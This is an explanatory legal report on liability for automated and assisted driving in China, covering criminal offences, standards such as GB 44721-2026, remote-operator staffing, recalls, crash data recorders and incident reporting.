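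Responsibility is most disputed for the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car. If that person takes over, can avoid a crash and carelessly fails to, they are guilty like any other driver. If they never take over, Pi considers it wrong to call their inaction driving. Beijing's early test rules, by contrast, treated the test driver as the driver in any crash. Scholars also disagree about whether a user may trust the system when it has given no warning. One view is that the user has no duty to watch the road. Another is that users are responsible if they could see that the system was failing and had time to act.

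Pi also argues that courts should not expect too much of someone who does take over. The car hands over control in the situations it cannot manage, and Pi compares taking over to grabbing the reins from a coachman who is about to faint. In Pi's view, a person who drives normally after taking over but cannot prevent the crash has committed no crime.

The Ministry of Public Security's 2021 proposal would have required the person in the driver's seat to stay alert and take over. Without such a duty in the 2026 draft, prosecutors would find it hard to identify which traffic rule a Level 3 user broke by responding too slowly.

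### Drunk drivers who leave the driving to the car

Dangerous driving carries one to six months of criminal detention and a fine. The Supreme People's Court addressed how this offense applies to driver assistance in guiding case No. 271. Xinhua reported that a man named Wang drank alcohol, switched on his car's assistance system and used an illegal device to defeat its driver monitoring. He then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. Wang received one month and 15 days of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. According to Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026), the ruling applies even to drivers who leave the driver's seat.

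Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) also reported that drivers remain liable after leaving the driver's seat, because an assistance system cannot replace the driver and the person who activates it is therefore still performing the driving task.

A similar case followed in Wuhan. According to Huanqiu's *男子酒后开“智驾”回家醉倒红绿灯前* (2026), another man named Wang set his Level 2 car to drive him home at 40 to 50 km/h after an evening of drinking. Five minutes later it stopped at a red light, where he passed out. Firefighters broke a window to reach him. His blood alcohol level was 212 milligrams per 100 millilitres, more than two and a half times the threshold for drunk driving. The court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 3,000 yuan.

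Neither man could have escaped conviction by saying he trusted the car. The law scholar Zhang Kewen argues in *危险驾驶罪的客观不法与主观罪责* that the legislature created this offence partly so that drivers could not use their confidence that nothing would go wrong as an excuse. The same reasoning applies to confidence in an assistance system.

The guiding case does not settle how drunk-driving law applies at Level 3 and above. A drunk passenger in the back of a robotaxi is plainly not driving. A drunk person in a Level 3 car is not driving while the system is active, but becomes a drunk driver once they take over. It would be safer to ban people from using a Level 3 system while drunk, since they may have to take control within seconds, but the draft has no specific rule on this.

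Under guiding case No. 272, someone who tricks or goads another person into driving drunk can be an accomplice if the circumstances are serious. Brief encouragement, such as telling a friend that the police won't catch them, is usually not enough. The same approach could apply to someone who persuades a drunk friend to let a Level 2 car drive them home.

### Work safety offences

The offence that best fits a robotaxi company's staff is causing a major accident at work. It covers both people who manage dangerous work and those who do it, and the basic sentence is again up to three years. Pi argues that a test driver who should have taken over but did not could be guilty of this offence, because their job is to keep the test safe.

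A remote operator who ignores an alert could be guilty on the same basis, and so could the maintenance supervisor in the earlier example, who sent out a robotaxi knowing that its camera had failed. An engineer who released an update without a required safety test might also be guilty, but prosecutors would have to show that the missing test led to the death. A commuter in a private car would not normally fall under this offence because they are not at work.

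A related offence, in Article 134-1, can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers disabling safety monitoring or refusing an official order to fix a serious hazard, if this creates a real danger of a major accident.

The company cannot commit these offences, but it can face a large administrative fine. Under the Work Safety Law, a company responsible for a work accident faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million yuan, even if only one person dies. The draft revision would require the police to report commercial road transport accidents to emergency management officials, which could lead to such a fine for a robotaxi operator. The fine would be far heavier than any penalty under Article 130, but the company would have to be at fault.

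### Substandard products

Making or selling products that fail safety standards is the only offence in the table for which a court can convict a company. The court fines the company and can imprison the people directly responsible. The offence requires intent, so an honest mistake on the production line is not enough to convict.

A conviction also requires that the product failed to meet a safety standard, and few such standards have existed for driving software. Pi argues that strict standards would delay the technology, while lax ones would give manufacturers a "licence to kill", because a company that met them could treat compensation for deaths as a business cost. Standards also describe the car as it leaves the factory. If the software keeps learning on the road, prosecutors may be unable to connect a later error to how the company made the software.

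Another difficulty is that some dangerous choices are deliberate. An engineer might program a car to protect its passengers in an unavoidable crash, even if it then hits a pedestrian. The German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend has suggested judging the program by what the law would allow a human driver to do in the same emergency. Pi replies that the engineer faces no emergency. Unlike a driver, who has to react in an instant, a company decides months in advance and may have a commercial reason to favour its customers.

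### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire. Three people died, including the driver. According to Xiaomi's 1 April account, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its navigation assistance on when it reached roadworks. The system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within another three seconds. Its last known speed was about 97 km/h.

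It is unclear what happened in the courts. The function was driver assistance, so the person at the wheel was legally the driver throughout. Chinese criminal procedure does not allow the prosecution of someone who has died. Prosecutors would have had to charge Xiaomi or its staff with a product or work safety offence, and no mandatory standard for Level 2 systems was in force. Regulators later tightened the rules on driver assistance. The families could still bring civil claims if a defect in the car contributed to the deaths.

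The crash also shows that a rule that always holds the driver responsible can achieve little when the driver has only a few seconds to act. Prosecutors can use it to charge a driver who abandoned the controls, as in Wang's case, but it does not help them judge a system that warns an attentive driver too late.

### When no individual is at fault

Suppose the robotaxi that killed the cyclist had a working camera and the maintenance supervisor did nothing wrong. The software mistook the red light for green. The engineers had tested the software properly, and the remote operator received no alert.

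Suppose a driverless car that meets the applicable standards runs a red light and kills a cyclist, and nobody has broken a work safety rule. Nobody was driving, so nobody committed the crime of causing a traffic accident. Under Article 16 of the Criminal Law, harm that a person could not have foreseen or prevented is not a crime. The cyclist's family would receive compensation. Under the draft, the manufacturer would also be responsible for the red-light violation and might be fined a few hundred yuan.

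A few scholars propose punishing the car itself by deleting its data or destroying it. Pi rejects this and compares even the most advanced automated car to a well-bred horse, which people use for transport and do not prosecute. A more serious proposal is to make the manufacturer criminally liable.

Pi's main argument for this is that compensation alone does not make companies careful enough. He cites the Ford Pinto, an American car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. In his account, Ford knew about the defect but calculated that a recall would cost more than paying the victims. A manufacturer also keeps control of its driving software after the sale, so it is best able to prevent further crashes. Finally, a large company can be badly run without any one employee having done enough wrong to go to prison.

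Opponents reply that criminal law should be a last resort and that compensation and compulsory insurance can deal with these crashes. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Weigend, whose work Pi discusses, argue that a society that welcomes the benefits of automated cars should also accept that they will occasionally cause harm nobody expected. Pi answers that the manufacturer would get most of the benefit while the public bore the risk. Yet it would be hard to justify convicting a company for an error it could not foresee, since the law does not convict a human driver who has a heart attack without warning.

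The Pinto example supports a narrower offence, because Ford's wrong was to leave a known danger in place. Pi proposes an offence close to this, under which a manufacturer would be criminally liable if, in serious circumstances, it refused to carry out its safety duties while its cars were in use. Article 134-1 already punishes individuals in a similar way, and Pi's offence would extend this to companies.

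Under such a rule, the first cyclist's death would not lead to a conviction. If regulators then ordered the manufacturer to correct the software and the manufacturer kept the cars running unchanged, it could be convicted even if no second cyclist had died. This is better than liability for every fatal error, but it would work only if regulators learned about the first crash and its cause in time to give the order.

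## Duties of manufacturers and operators

Many of the rules on automated vehicles apply before anyone is hurt. A carmaker needs approval for a model before selling it and has to keep the software safe afterwards, while an operating company has to supervise the vehicles it runs. A company that neglects these duties risks a penalty, and the breach may help an injured person prove fault or a defect.

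### Approval and the first Level 3 permits

On 17 November 2023 the ministries for industry, public security, housing and transport launched a pilot to approve production-ready Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. A carmaker applies together with the company that will operate the vehicles. If the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves the model, the vehicles can use public roads in designated areas. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a reference list on the Newly Possible website, the pilot's first nine partnerships were public by June 2024. The first approvals followed in December 2025, for Changan's Deepal SL03 and a Level 3 version of BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S.

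The permits allowed self-driving only under narrow conditions. The Deepal could drive itself in a single lane in congested traffic, at up to 50 km/h, on certain expressways in Chongqing. The Arcfox could drive itself in a single lane at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Companies linked to the carmakers ran the first cars, so private buyers could not yet use the function.

Article 96 of the draft revision would require manufacturers and importers to ensure that a system cannot start outside its design operating conditions. If an Arcfox drove itself at 95 km/h and hit someone, the victim could argue that the car was defective because it allowed automated driving at a speed its maker had never shown to be safe. The ministries could also suspend or remove the carmaker from the pilot.

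Robotaxi companies have mostly gained access to public roads under separate testing and demonstration rules that three ministries issued in 2021. City authorities apply these rules and decide where each fleet may operate.

### The safety standard for automated driving

A mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard.

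Under the new standard, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. It must also not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes more specific requirements:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer must manage risks from the design stage until after the vehicles are on the road.
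- **Driving.** The standard has requirements for various driving situations. It also defines when a system must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as bringing the car to a safe stop when it cannot continue.
- **Handover.** People must be able to switch the system on and off safely, and a Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.
- **Information.** The manufacturer must explain the system's limits and the user's role through channels such as the manual, its website and the car's screen.

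Approval involves reviews of the manufacturer's safety management and safety documents, and tests by an outside organisation on a closed track, on public roads and in simulation. The tests can cover only a small sample of the situations a car will meet, so approval depends heavily on the documents.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the June draft of the standard required a "safety case", in which the manufacturer makes a claim about what its system can do, explains why the claim is true and supports it with evidence. For example, it might claim that a car travelling at 60 km/h can stop for a pedestrian on an unlit road, and support this with track tests and simulations. These documents could also help a victim. If they show that engineers knew the system had trouble detecting pedestrians in dark clothing, the manufacturer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

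The June draft set different requirements for the two levels. A Level 3 system had to warn the user in time and carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user did not take over. This would help the commuter in the red-light example, because the car should not simply switch itself off after three seconds without a response. An earlier draft, from February, was more specific about what the car should do. According to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems*, the car had to be able to change lanes and park where it would not obstruct traffic.

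The June draft required a Level 4 system to manage risks without relying on remote assistance to do the driving, so a robotaxi company could not make up for weak software by having staff steer from a control room. TechNode reported that the final text also covers remote assistance.

New models must comply with the standard from July 2027, but the June draft gave already approved models until 1 August 2028. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling an older, noncompliant Level 3 model for 13 months after the standard took effect. After that, it could not legally make or sell noncompliant cars.

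Regulators may also soon ask for more testing. In October 2026 four agencies proposed at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability testing for new vehicle products, plus at least a year of weather testing, including two winters and a summer.

### The traffic-rule test

A car can drive safely and still break traffic rules, for example by dropping off a passenger where stopping is illegal. Article 96 of the draft would require an automated vehicle model to pass a separate test of whether it obeys the rules. A qualified testing agency would run the test when the manufacturer or importer applies for approval.

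The Ministry of Public Security is leading work on a mandatory standard for this test, and public consultation opened on 3 September 2026. The project began in January 2026 with an 18-month schedule. The standard would take effect a year after publication, or about mid-2028 if the project stays on schedule. The legislature could pass the revision well before then, in which case the ministry would need an interim test.

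The draft does not require a new test after a software update, so a model could pass in 2028 and not be retested after a 2029 update that changed how it handled junctions. The ministry could address this in the testing procedures it must write under Article 103, perhaps by requiring another test whenever an update significantly changes how the car drives.

Passing the agency's tests would be a weak defence if the car later ran a red light, because it would show only that the model obeyed the rules in the situations tested. The manufacturer would still have to deal with the police over the violation under Article 97, and a court could still find the driving substandard.

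### Safety operators and remote operators

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, published on 5 December 2023, set separate staffing rules for commercial transport. "Trial" means that the ministry issued the guidelines provisionally, not as a consultation draft.

| Service | Minimum staff |
|---|---|
| City bus or other passenger road transport, apart from taxis | One driver or safety operator on board |
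| Freight | In principle, a safety operator on board |
| Taxi at Level 3 or Level 4 | One safety operator on board |
| Taxi at Level 5 | One remote operator for every three vehicles, in designated areas and with the city government's approval |

The taxi guidelines allow remote supervision only at Level 5, but many Level 4 robotaxis run with nobody in the driver's seat. This mismatch probably exists because the guidelines cover only vehicles with product approval, while driverless fleets generally run under the testing and demonstration rules. If a Level 4 robotaxi model received full approval, its operating company would have to put a safety operator in every car unless the ministry changed the rule.

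The guidelines also require operating companies to hold the appropriate transport licences and have a safety plan covering staffing, risks and emergencies. They must have the plan professionally reviewed and submit it to the local transport, police and emergency authorities. They must retrain safety operators after a change to the driving software, and show passengers how to use the safety equipment and get out in an emergency. They may not carry dangerous goods.

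The guidelines also require the operating company and the manufacturer to set out their responsibilities in a contract. The contract can provide the express right of recourse that the Civil Code lacks, for example by making the manufacturer repay the operating company after a crash caused by the manufacturer's software. It cannot reduce what the companies owe the victim.

A ministry document of this kind cannot create penalties, so officials must use other laws. The Work Safety Law lets them fine a company up to 50,000 yuan for leaving a safety hazard in place and shut down its operations if it refuses to act. A shutdown would cost the operator of several hundred robotaxis far more than the fine.

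### Stricter city rules

Cities can require more than the ministry does. Shanghai's latest rules on testing and demonstration, in force since 30 October 2026, require by default one remote operator for each vehicle without a safety operator on board. A company can apply to have each remote operator supervise up to three vehicles. If a vehicle breaks down and cannot continue, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes.

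With 300 robotaxis on the road, a company would need 300 remote operators at a time under Shanghai's default rule but only 100 under the ministry's ratio. Companies can reasonably say that a person watching one reliable car has almost nothing to do, but several cars could well need help at once because they share software and a communications network. Someone supervising three cars can guide one out of a junction but may have to leave the other two where they are. The 15-minute rule provides some protection when remote supervision fails.

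Other places have focused on training and experience:

- **Jiangmen**, in Guangdong province, requires remote operators to complete 40 hours of training and 50 hours of remote operation with test vehicles. Each may supervise up to three vehicles.
- **Xinjiang** generally requires 5,000 kilometres of road testing before a vehicle with a remote operator can begin demonstration service. With a safety operator on board, 1,000 kilometres or 240 hours is enough.
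- **Pingshan**, a district of Shenzhen, generally requires 15,000 kilometres of local testing before a company can leave the driver's seat empty. Another 8,000 kilometres of driverless testing must follow before demonstration service begins.
- **Chongqing** requires manufacturers to assess how their systems cope with steep gradients, sharp bends, bridges, tunnels, rain and fog.

The usual sanction is the loss of permission to operate. Shanghai can suspend or end a company's activities if, for example, it has too few safety staff or changes its software without approval. The sanction applies only inside the city, so a suspended fleet could keep running elsewhere with the same software until another authority intervened.

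### Updates, recalls and advertising

In February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator issued a joint notice on approval, recalls and software updates. Under the notice, a carmaker must file an update with the ministry before sending it to cars, and needs approval if it affects automated driving. Companies must also not exaggerate what their systems can do.

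A carmaker must report a software update that corrects a safety defect to the market regulator as a recall, even if the car never goes to a garage. A company might prefer to describe such a fix as "improved recognition of stationary vehicles". The recall label matters to victims because someone who hit a stationary lorry the month before can learn from the notice that the car may have been defective.

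A manufacturer that conceals a defect or refuses a recall order faces a fine of 1% to 10% of the value of the affected vehicles. For 100,000 cars worth 200,000 yuan each, the fine would be between 200 million and 2 billion yuan, at least ten times the total red-light fines in the earlier example.

Since 1 July 2026, new applications for model approval have been subject to a mandatory standard on software updates, which requires carmakers to have a system for managing updates and sets technical requirements for the vehicles. Some cities add their own checks. Shenzhen requires manufacturers or sellers to file updates to automated-driving functions with the industry authorities, and Shanghai requires companies running tests and demonstrations to get approval for major software changes. Waiting for approval could delay an urgent fix, but a company that knows its software is dangerous can take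 its fleet off the road in the meantime.

False advertising carries a fine of three to five times the cost of the advertisements, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if officials cannot work out the cost. In August 2026, four agencies began a one-year enforcement campaign that includes checking whether carmakers have tested their driving systems properly and whether their marketing matches what the cars can do. A misleading claim can also count against a carmaker in a civil case, as it did in the Huaihua case on automatic braking.

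### The standard for driver assistance

The mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the one for automated driving. It has separate requirements for systems that work in a single lane, work across several lanes or follow a navigation route, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. More than 30% of new passenger cars in 2026 had the navigation type.

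China's national standard for combined driver assistance systems covers how the system performs, what data it records and how it communicates with the driver. Carmakers must also provide instruction manuals and user training. Assessment combines track tests, road tests and document reviews. Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, expects the standard to help officials approve and supervise products and, after a crash, trace what happened.

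The person at the wheel remains the driver under this standard, so a carmaker's breach does not excuse an inattentive driver. The breach does give the victim, and sometimes the driver, a stronger claim against the carmaker. In a future case like the Xiaomi SU7 crash, the families could ask whether the system's warnings met a national minimum.

### Training the people who use the car

Article 102 of the draft would require manufacturers and importers, or a company acting for them, to train the owners and managers of automated vehicles. These companies would also have to provide clear manuals and videos on driving and emergencies, and truthfully describe the conditions in which the vehicles are designed to operate.

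The manufacturer's duty to provide training does not extend to everyone who might drive the car. In the Beijing judges' example, Liu bought a Level 3 car and lent it to Zhou. The manufacturer would have to train Liu but not Zhou, who had to respond to the takeover request. The same problem would arise with rented cars. A sensible solution would be a short lesson on the car's screen that new users had to complete before switching on the system.

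Chapter 8 of the draft sets no specific penalty for failing to provide training, so the duty may matter more in civil cases. If Zhou did not understand the warning sound, the pedestrian could argue that poor instructions made the car defective. If the manufacturer had explained the sound clearly and Zhou had ignored it, it could argue that Zhou was to blame. But training should not excuse a badly designed handover, since no training can prepare someone to take control safely in one second.

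### Suspending or banning a system

Article 101 of the draft would have the Ministry of Public Security and other departments assess the road safety risks of automated-driving functions. If a system posed a risk, the authorities would order the manufacturer or importer to suspend or end its use. They could also require remedies such as a recall or refunds.

Every car poses some risk, but the draft does not specify how serious a risk must be to justify a suspension. It also sets no deadline for reviewing a suspension and no criteria for lifting one. A company could challenge an order under general administrative law, but clearer criteria would help both companies and regulators. Without them, regulators might hesitate to suspend a popular system after one death, or overreact to a widely shared video.

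If an order suspended a driving system, the owner of a Level 3 car could still drive it by hand, but a robotaxi company might have to stop its whole service. Newly Possible's translation of Article 157 refers to suspending particular versions of a driving system. Taking the same approach under Article 101 would let a company return to an older, safer version.

An order suspending a system would be useful evidence that a defect caused an earlier crash if it concerned the same error. It would not be proof, because regulators may act as a precaution before they know the cause. If the manufacturer kept the system running after the order and the same problem killed someone, the family could seek punitive damages.

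### Breach and compliance in civil claims

The table lists the main sanction for each duty and how a breach could help the victim. Items marked "draft" come from the draft revision.

| Duty | Who has it | Main sanction | Use in a civil claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain approval for the model, including the traffic-rule test (draft) | Manufacturer or importer | For making or selling unapproved models, confiscation and a possible fine of one to three times the vehicles' value (draft) | Evidence of a defect if the missing check would have revealed the problem |
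| Meet mandatory safety standards | Manufacturer | Confiscation and a fine of up to three times the products' value | Establishes a defect if the standard protects people or property |
| Staff and supervise vehicles | Operating company | Orders to correct, fines or suspension | Evidence of fault |
| Recall defective vehicles | Manufacturer | 1% to 10% of the vehicles' value for concealing a defect or refusing an ordered recall | Liability for further harm, and possibly punitive damages |
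| Advertise truthfully | Manufacturer or seller | Usually three to five times the advertising cost | Can support a claim for a defect or a misleading statement |
| Train owners and managers (draft) | Manufacturer or importer | No specific penalty | Evidence of inadequate warnings |
| Obey a suspension or ban (draft) | Manufacturer or importer | No specific fine in the draft | Evidence that the company knew of the danger |

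A victim still has to show that the breach caused the crash. The link is easy to see if a Level 3 car did not monitor whether its driver was ready to take over and the driver had fallen asleep, but a missing signature in the manufacturer's safety file probably had nothing to do with the collision. The new automated-driving standard covers the vehicle and the company's internal procedures, so only some of its requirements will help a victim prove that the car was defective.

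The requirement to match a competent and attentive driver is harder to apply. The system in the earlier example prevents 80 of 100 injuries but misses people stepping out from behind a parked lorry. Its manufacturer could argue that it meets the standard because it is five times safer overall. A victim could reply that an attentive driver would have braked in that situation. The reported wording does not clearly support either reading.

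The victim could also rely on the separate ban on unreasonable risks. A car that poses such a risk does not meet the standard, even if it has passed every test, so the manufacturer could not rely on test results alone to argue that the car was not defective under Article 46 of the Product Quality Law. Passing the tests should therefore count as evidence that the car was safe, but should not decide the case.

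An operating company's liability usually depends on fault. Suppose a remote operator is supervising six robotaxis, twice the number the city allows, and misses an alert from one because another needs help. The first robotaxi then hits a car, causing 1 million yuan in losses to its driver, who did nothing wrong. If the court finds the company at fault for understaffing, the driver can recover the full 1 million yuan instead of only 19,800 yuan.

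The staffing guidelines do not create civil liability, but a court can use them to decide how careful a company should have been. A company that gave a remote operator more vehicles than the guidelines permit could still avoid a finding of fault by showing that the extra vehicles made no difference, for example, because the crash happened half a second after the alert. Keeping to the permitted ratio would not excuse an operator who ignored an alert while watching a film.

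Blameless pedestrians and robotaxi passengers can recover damages without proving a breach of duty. A breach matters more to the operating company, which can use the manufacturer's breach to recover what it has paid.

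## Crash records, police investigation and incident reporting

After a crash, the traffic police have to establish whether a person or a system was driving. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice for engineers, notes that a collision could have no human witnesses, leaving only what the driving system recorded. The police therefore depend on electronic records, and the company they are investigating often holds most of them.

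### The automated-driving recorder

New passenger cars in China have an event data recorder, which stores basic information such as speed and braking. According to *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025), conventional recorders cover only several seconds around a crash, and the standards for them lack detailed requirements for automated driving. Since January 2026, a mandatory Chinese standard, *GB 44497-2024* (2024), has required a separate recorder for automated-driving systems.

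A draft specification on crash investigation from the China Road Traffic Safety Association, *智能网联汽车道路交通事故调查处理规范*, lists the data that police should collect from the recorders in automated vehicles. The recorder logs when and where the automated function switches on or off, requests a takeover, begins a minimum risk manoeuvre or has a serious failure. It also logs collision risks, collisions and a user's attempts to switch the function off. For some collisions, it locks the data so that later events cannot overwrite them.

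The record of a crash should cover at least the 15 seconds before it and the 5 seconds after it. The table lists the most useful data.

| Data | Minimum frequency | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 10 times a second | Whether and when the car slowed down |
| Type, position and relative speed of detected objects | 10 times a second | Whether the system detected the pedestrian |
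| Images from outside the car | 4 times a second | What was actually on the road |
| Steering, speed or braking that the system requested | 4 times a second | What the system was trying to do |
| Whether the person in the driver's seat was present, belted and able to take over | Twice a second | Whether a takeover was realistic |
| Use of the pedals and steering wheel | Twice a second | What the person did |

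Investigators can compare the images with the list of detected objects. If a pedestrian is clearly visible in the images but listed as a traffic cone, the system misidentified them. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the system may have failed to detect them. However, the recorder is only required to store eight objects at a time, so at a crowded crossing it might have left out the injured person even if the system detected them.

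The recorder's data would answer most of the questions in the earlier red-light example, in which a commuter takes over a Level 3 car just before the stop line, because the whole sequence fits easily within 15 seconds. The log also shows whether the system switched itself off or a person did, which addresses part of Zheng Fei's concern about carmakers deactivating their systems before a crash. But the log records times only to the nearest second, so police might need the images, which have more precise time stamps, to tell whether the commuter took over before or after the line.

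These data are less complete for a robotaxi. The list covers a person in the driver's seat but has no entry for instructions from a remote operator. Police would have to get the company's own logs to find out whether a control-room employee told the car to proceed.

Test fleets have to keep longer recordings. The 2021 road-testing rules require companies to record at least the 90 seconds before a crash or system failure, including video from inside and outside the vehicle and any remote commands, and to keep the data for at least a year. Shenzhen's regulation also requires 90 seconds but lets companies delete the data after 30 days. That is long enough for police who act quickly, but a victim who spends two months in hospital before looking for a lawyer could find that the company has lawfully deleted the recording.

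### How the police obtain the data

The Ministry of Public Security's current crash-handling procedures let police collect recordings from vehicles, positioning devices and surveillance cameras, along with any other relevant evidence. In 2026 the ministry proposed in *关于修改〈道路交通事故处理程序规定〉的决定（征求意见稿）* to explicitly add automated-driving recorders, event data recorders, the terminals that connect cars to remote services, and the platforms that monitor vehicles. The ministry explained that such data had become a new type of evidence in crash investigations.

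The proposal says the changes would take effect in 2026 but leaves the month and day blank. It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted it. "Other evidence" already covers these records, so the main benefit of adoption would be that a company could no longer argue about whether a particular device was on the list.

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would put similar powers into national law. In Newly Possible's translation, three articles deal with data:

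- **Article 87** lets police investigating any crash take electronic data from the vehicle and keep the vehicle itself as evidence.
- **Article 98** lets them retrieve data from an automated vehicle that crashed while its automated function was active. The manufacturer or importer, or a company acting for it, has to cooperate.
- **Article 100** requires manufacturers to give the police the data they need for investigating crashes and violations. For an imported vehicle, the importer has to appoint a suitable organisation in China to do this.

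None of these articles expressly requires the operating company to hand over data unless it is, or acts for, the manufacturer. A robotaxi company that buys its cars from another company may hold the remote operator's logs, the maintenance records and the passenger video. Police could still request this material under their general powers, but the draft should name the operating company alongside the manufacturer.

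The draft also sets no deadline or format for providing data and does not specify how long companies must keep the data. The association's more precise specification would have companies provide raw vehicle data within 2 hours of a crash, or within 24 hours if they could not do so at the scene. Police would extract the data themselves or supervise an outside specialist. The company would also have to supply the tools needed to analyse the data.

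This specification would be voluntary. The Ministry of Public Security's road safety research centre led the drafting, with the Jiangsu traffic police, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan. The drafters wrote that police did not know how to investigate these crashes and that this was holding back the vehicles' entry onto public roads. The final version, T/CTS 30, is a "guide" that offers suggestions for investigating crashes involving Level 3 automation and above.

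The draft revision sets no specific penalty for withholding data from the police, so a company that does so risks little under it. Destroying data is riskier, because under the current crash procedures a party that deliberately destroys evidence bears full responsibility for the crash. Police could apply this rule to a company that wiped a recorder if they treated the company as a party to the crash and showed that it acted deliberately. Routine deletion after 30 days would probably not count as deliberate destruction.

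### Expert appraisal and the accident determination

Police can measure skid marks and check a traffic light themselves, but they usually need experts to interpret a driving system's data. Huang and colleagues (2023), from a vehicle engineering institute in Chongqing, argue in *无人驾驶汽车交通事故痕迹物证鉴定方法的思考与探索* that driverless crashes involve more complicated factors than conventional ones and that their causes are harder to identify.

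Under Article 87 of the draft, police must use a qualified institution for appraisals and give the parties copies of its report. Anyone who disagrees with the report has three days to request a new appraisal. That is very little time to find an engineer who can check an analysis of sensor data, and someone in intensive care could easily miss the deadline. A longer period for automated-driving data would be fairer.

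Article 88 requires the police to issue the accident determination promptly and to give reasons for it. Under the current procedures, they normally have 10 days after examining the scene or, if they need an appraisal, 5 days after the result becomes final. The appraisal can take 30 days, or up to 60 with approval from a higher police authority. If the police cannot establish the basic facts or the cause, they issue a certificate recording what they know and do not assign responsibility.

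The association's draft also proposes naming the safety operator as the party on the vehicle's side if the automated function was off. If the function was on, the party would be the manufacturer or the operating company, unless evidence showed that the safety operator caused the crash. The draft does not explain how police should choose between the two companies. The choice would affect who could challenge the determination, but it would not decide who compensates the victim.

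Police can sometimes assign responsibility without analysing the software. On 1 June 2026, a Pony.ai robotaxi in Beijing began to change lanes and then braked suddenly, and the car behind hit it. 快科技's *小马智行无人车撞车后直接驶离* (2026) reports that the police held the robotaxi fully responsible because its lane change had obstructed traffic in the other lane. Why the software braked would matter only in a defect claim.

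The robotaxi then drove away. Pony.ai said that a remote operator knew about the collision immediately, that the car parked in a safe place, and that company staff went there, took photographs and called the police. Article 85 of the draft revision requires "the driver" to stop immediately, protect the scene and help anyone injured, but it does not assign these duties to anyone when a car has no driver. Under the association's draft, remote staff would stop the car, call the police, send someone to the scene and stay in contact with the other people involved until that person arrived. National law should include a similar duty, because an empty car has no one inside to call an ambulance for an injured cyclist.

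The ministry's 2026 proposal would also change how a higher police authority reviews a disputed determination. The authority could uphold a determination with minor errors that did not affect the conclusion, once the original officers had corrected or explained them. It would order a new investigation if, for example, the main facts were unclear, the main evidence was insufficient or the division of responsibility was wrong. A victim who found that the police had never obtained the robotaxi's data would have a good argument for a new investigation.

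### Whether a victim can obtain the data

In practice, the manufacturer or operating company usually controls the data, even if the car's owner has the recorder. Reading the recorder may require the manufacturer's tools, and records of remote assistance are normally stored on a company's servers.

In June 2025 a doctoral student in Xiamen was riding a shared electric bicycle from Hello, which also runs robotaxis, when it lost power and its rear wheel locked. *哈啰断电锁死导致博士生十级伤残，最终赔付21.5万* (杨, 2026) reports the student's account that police tried several times to obtain the company's logs and failed. Police did find campus surveillance video of the bicycle suddenly shaking and falling over, and the company's own inspection confirmed the power failure. The student sued for about 265,000 yuan, and the company agreed in court mediation to pay 215,000.

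A robotaxi victim can seek evidence about the crash in several ways, including from the police. Under the current crash procedures, parties who have received the determination can read and copy the police evidence, but access is restricted if it contains trade secrets or private information. Article 107 of the draft revision would likewise require the police to keep business secrets confidential. A manufacturer could claim that detailed sensor data reveal how its software works. Police could reasonably withhold source code, but the car's speed, its braking and the images of the collision should rarely be secret.

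The Personal Information Protection Law gives people a general right to view and copy information about themselves. A pedestrian could use it to request video in which they appear, although the company might first have to hide other people's faces. The right would be less useful for obtaining the system's internal records. A victim who sues can also ask the court to order disclosure, but by then the company may have deleted data that nobody had asked it to keep.

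Chapter 6 of the draft does not give victims a direct right to crash data. A short article could require companies to preserve the data from every injury crash until any claim has ended, and to give the injured person a readable summary. The police would still need the raw data to check whether the summary was accurate.

### What companies have to report

Calling the police after a crash does not necessarily inform the regulators who license the fleet. Separate rules cover reporting to those regulators, and the table lists the main ones. Rows marked "association draft" describe voluntary practice, not legal duties.

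| Event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Content | Sanction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that injures someone (Road Traffic Safety Law) | Driver, to traffic police | Immediately | The crash and any injuries | Penalties for fleeing, and usually full responsibility | None required |
| Death, serious injury or wrecked vehicle in a test or demonstration (2021 rules) | Testing company, to city or provincial authorities | 24 hours, then a full report within 5 working days of the determination | Circumstances, then cause and responsibility | Possible suspension of activities | None required |
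| Work accident with casualties (State Council regulation) | Head of the company, to county emergency officials | 1 hour after learning of it | Time, place, casualties and estimated loss | Fines for the company and its head | Government publishes the outcome, apart from secrets |
| Any Level 3 or 4 crash (association draft) | Manufacturer or operating company, to traffic police | 3 working days | Data, injuries, cause and planned corrections | Police inform the city authority | None |
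| All crashes in a month (association draft) | Operating company, to traffic police and the local government's data platform | Monthly | Basic information on each crash | Police may request a correction plan | None |
| Crash with death, serious injury, heavy property loss or major social impact (association draft) | Operating company, to the local platform | 24 hours | Circumstances | None stated | None |
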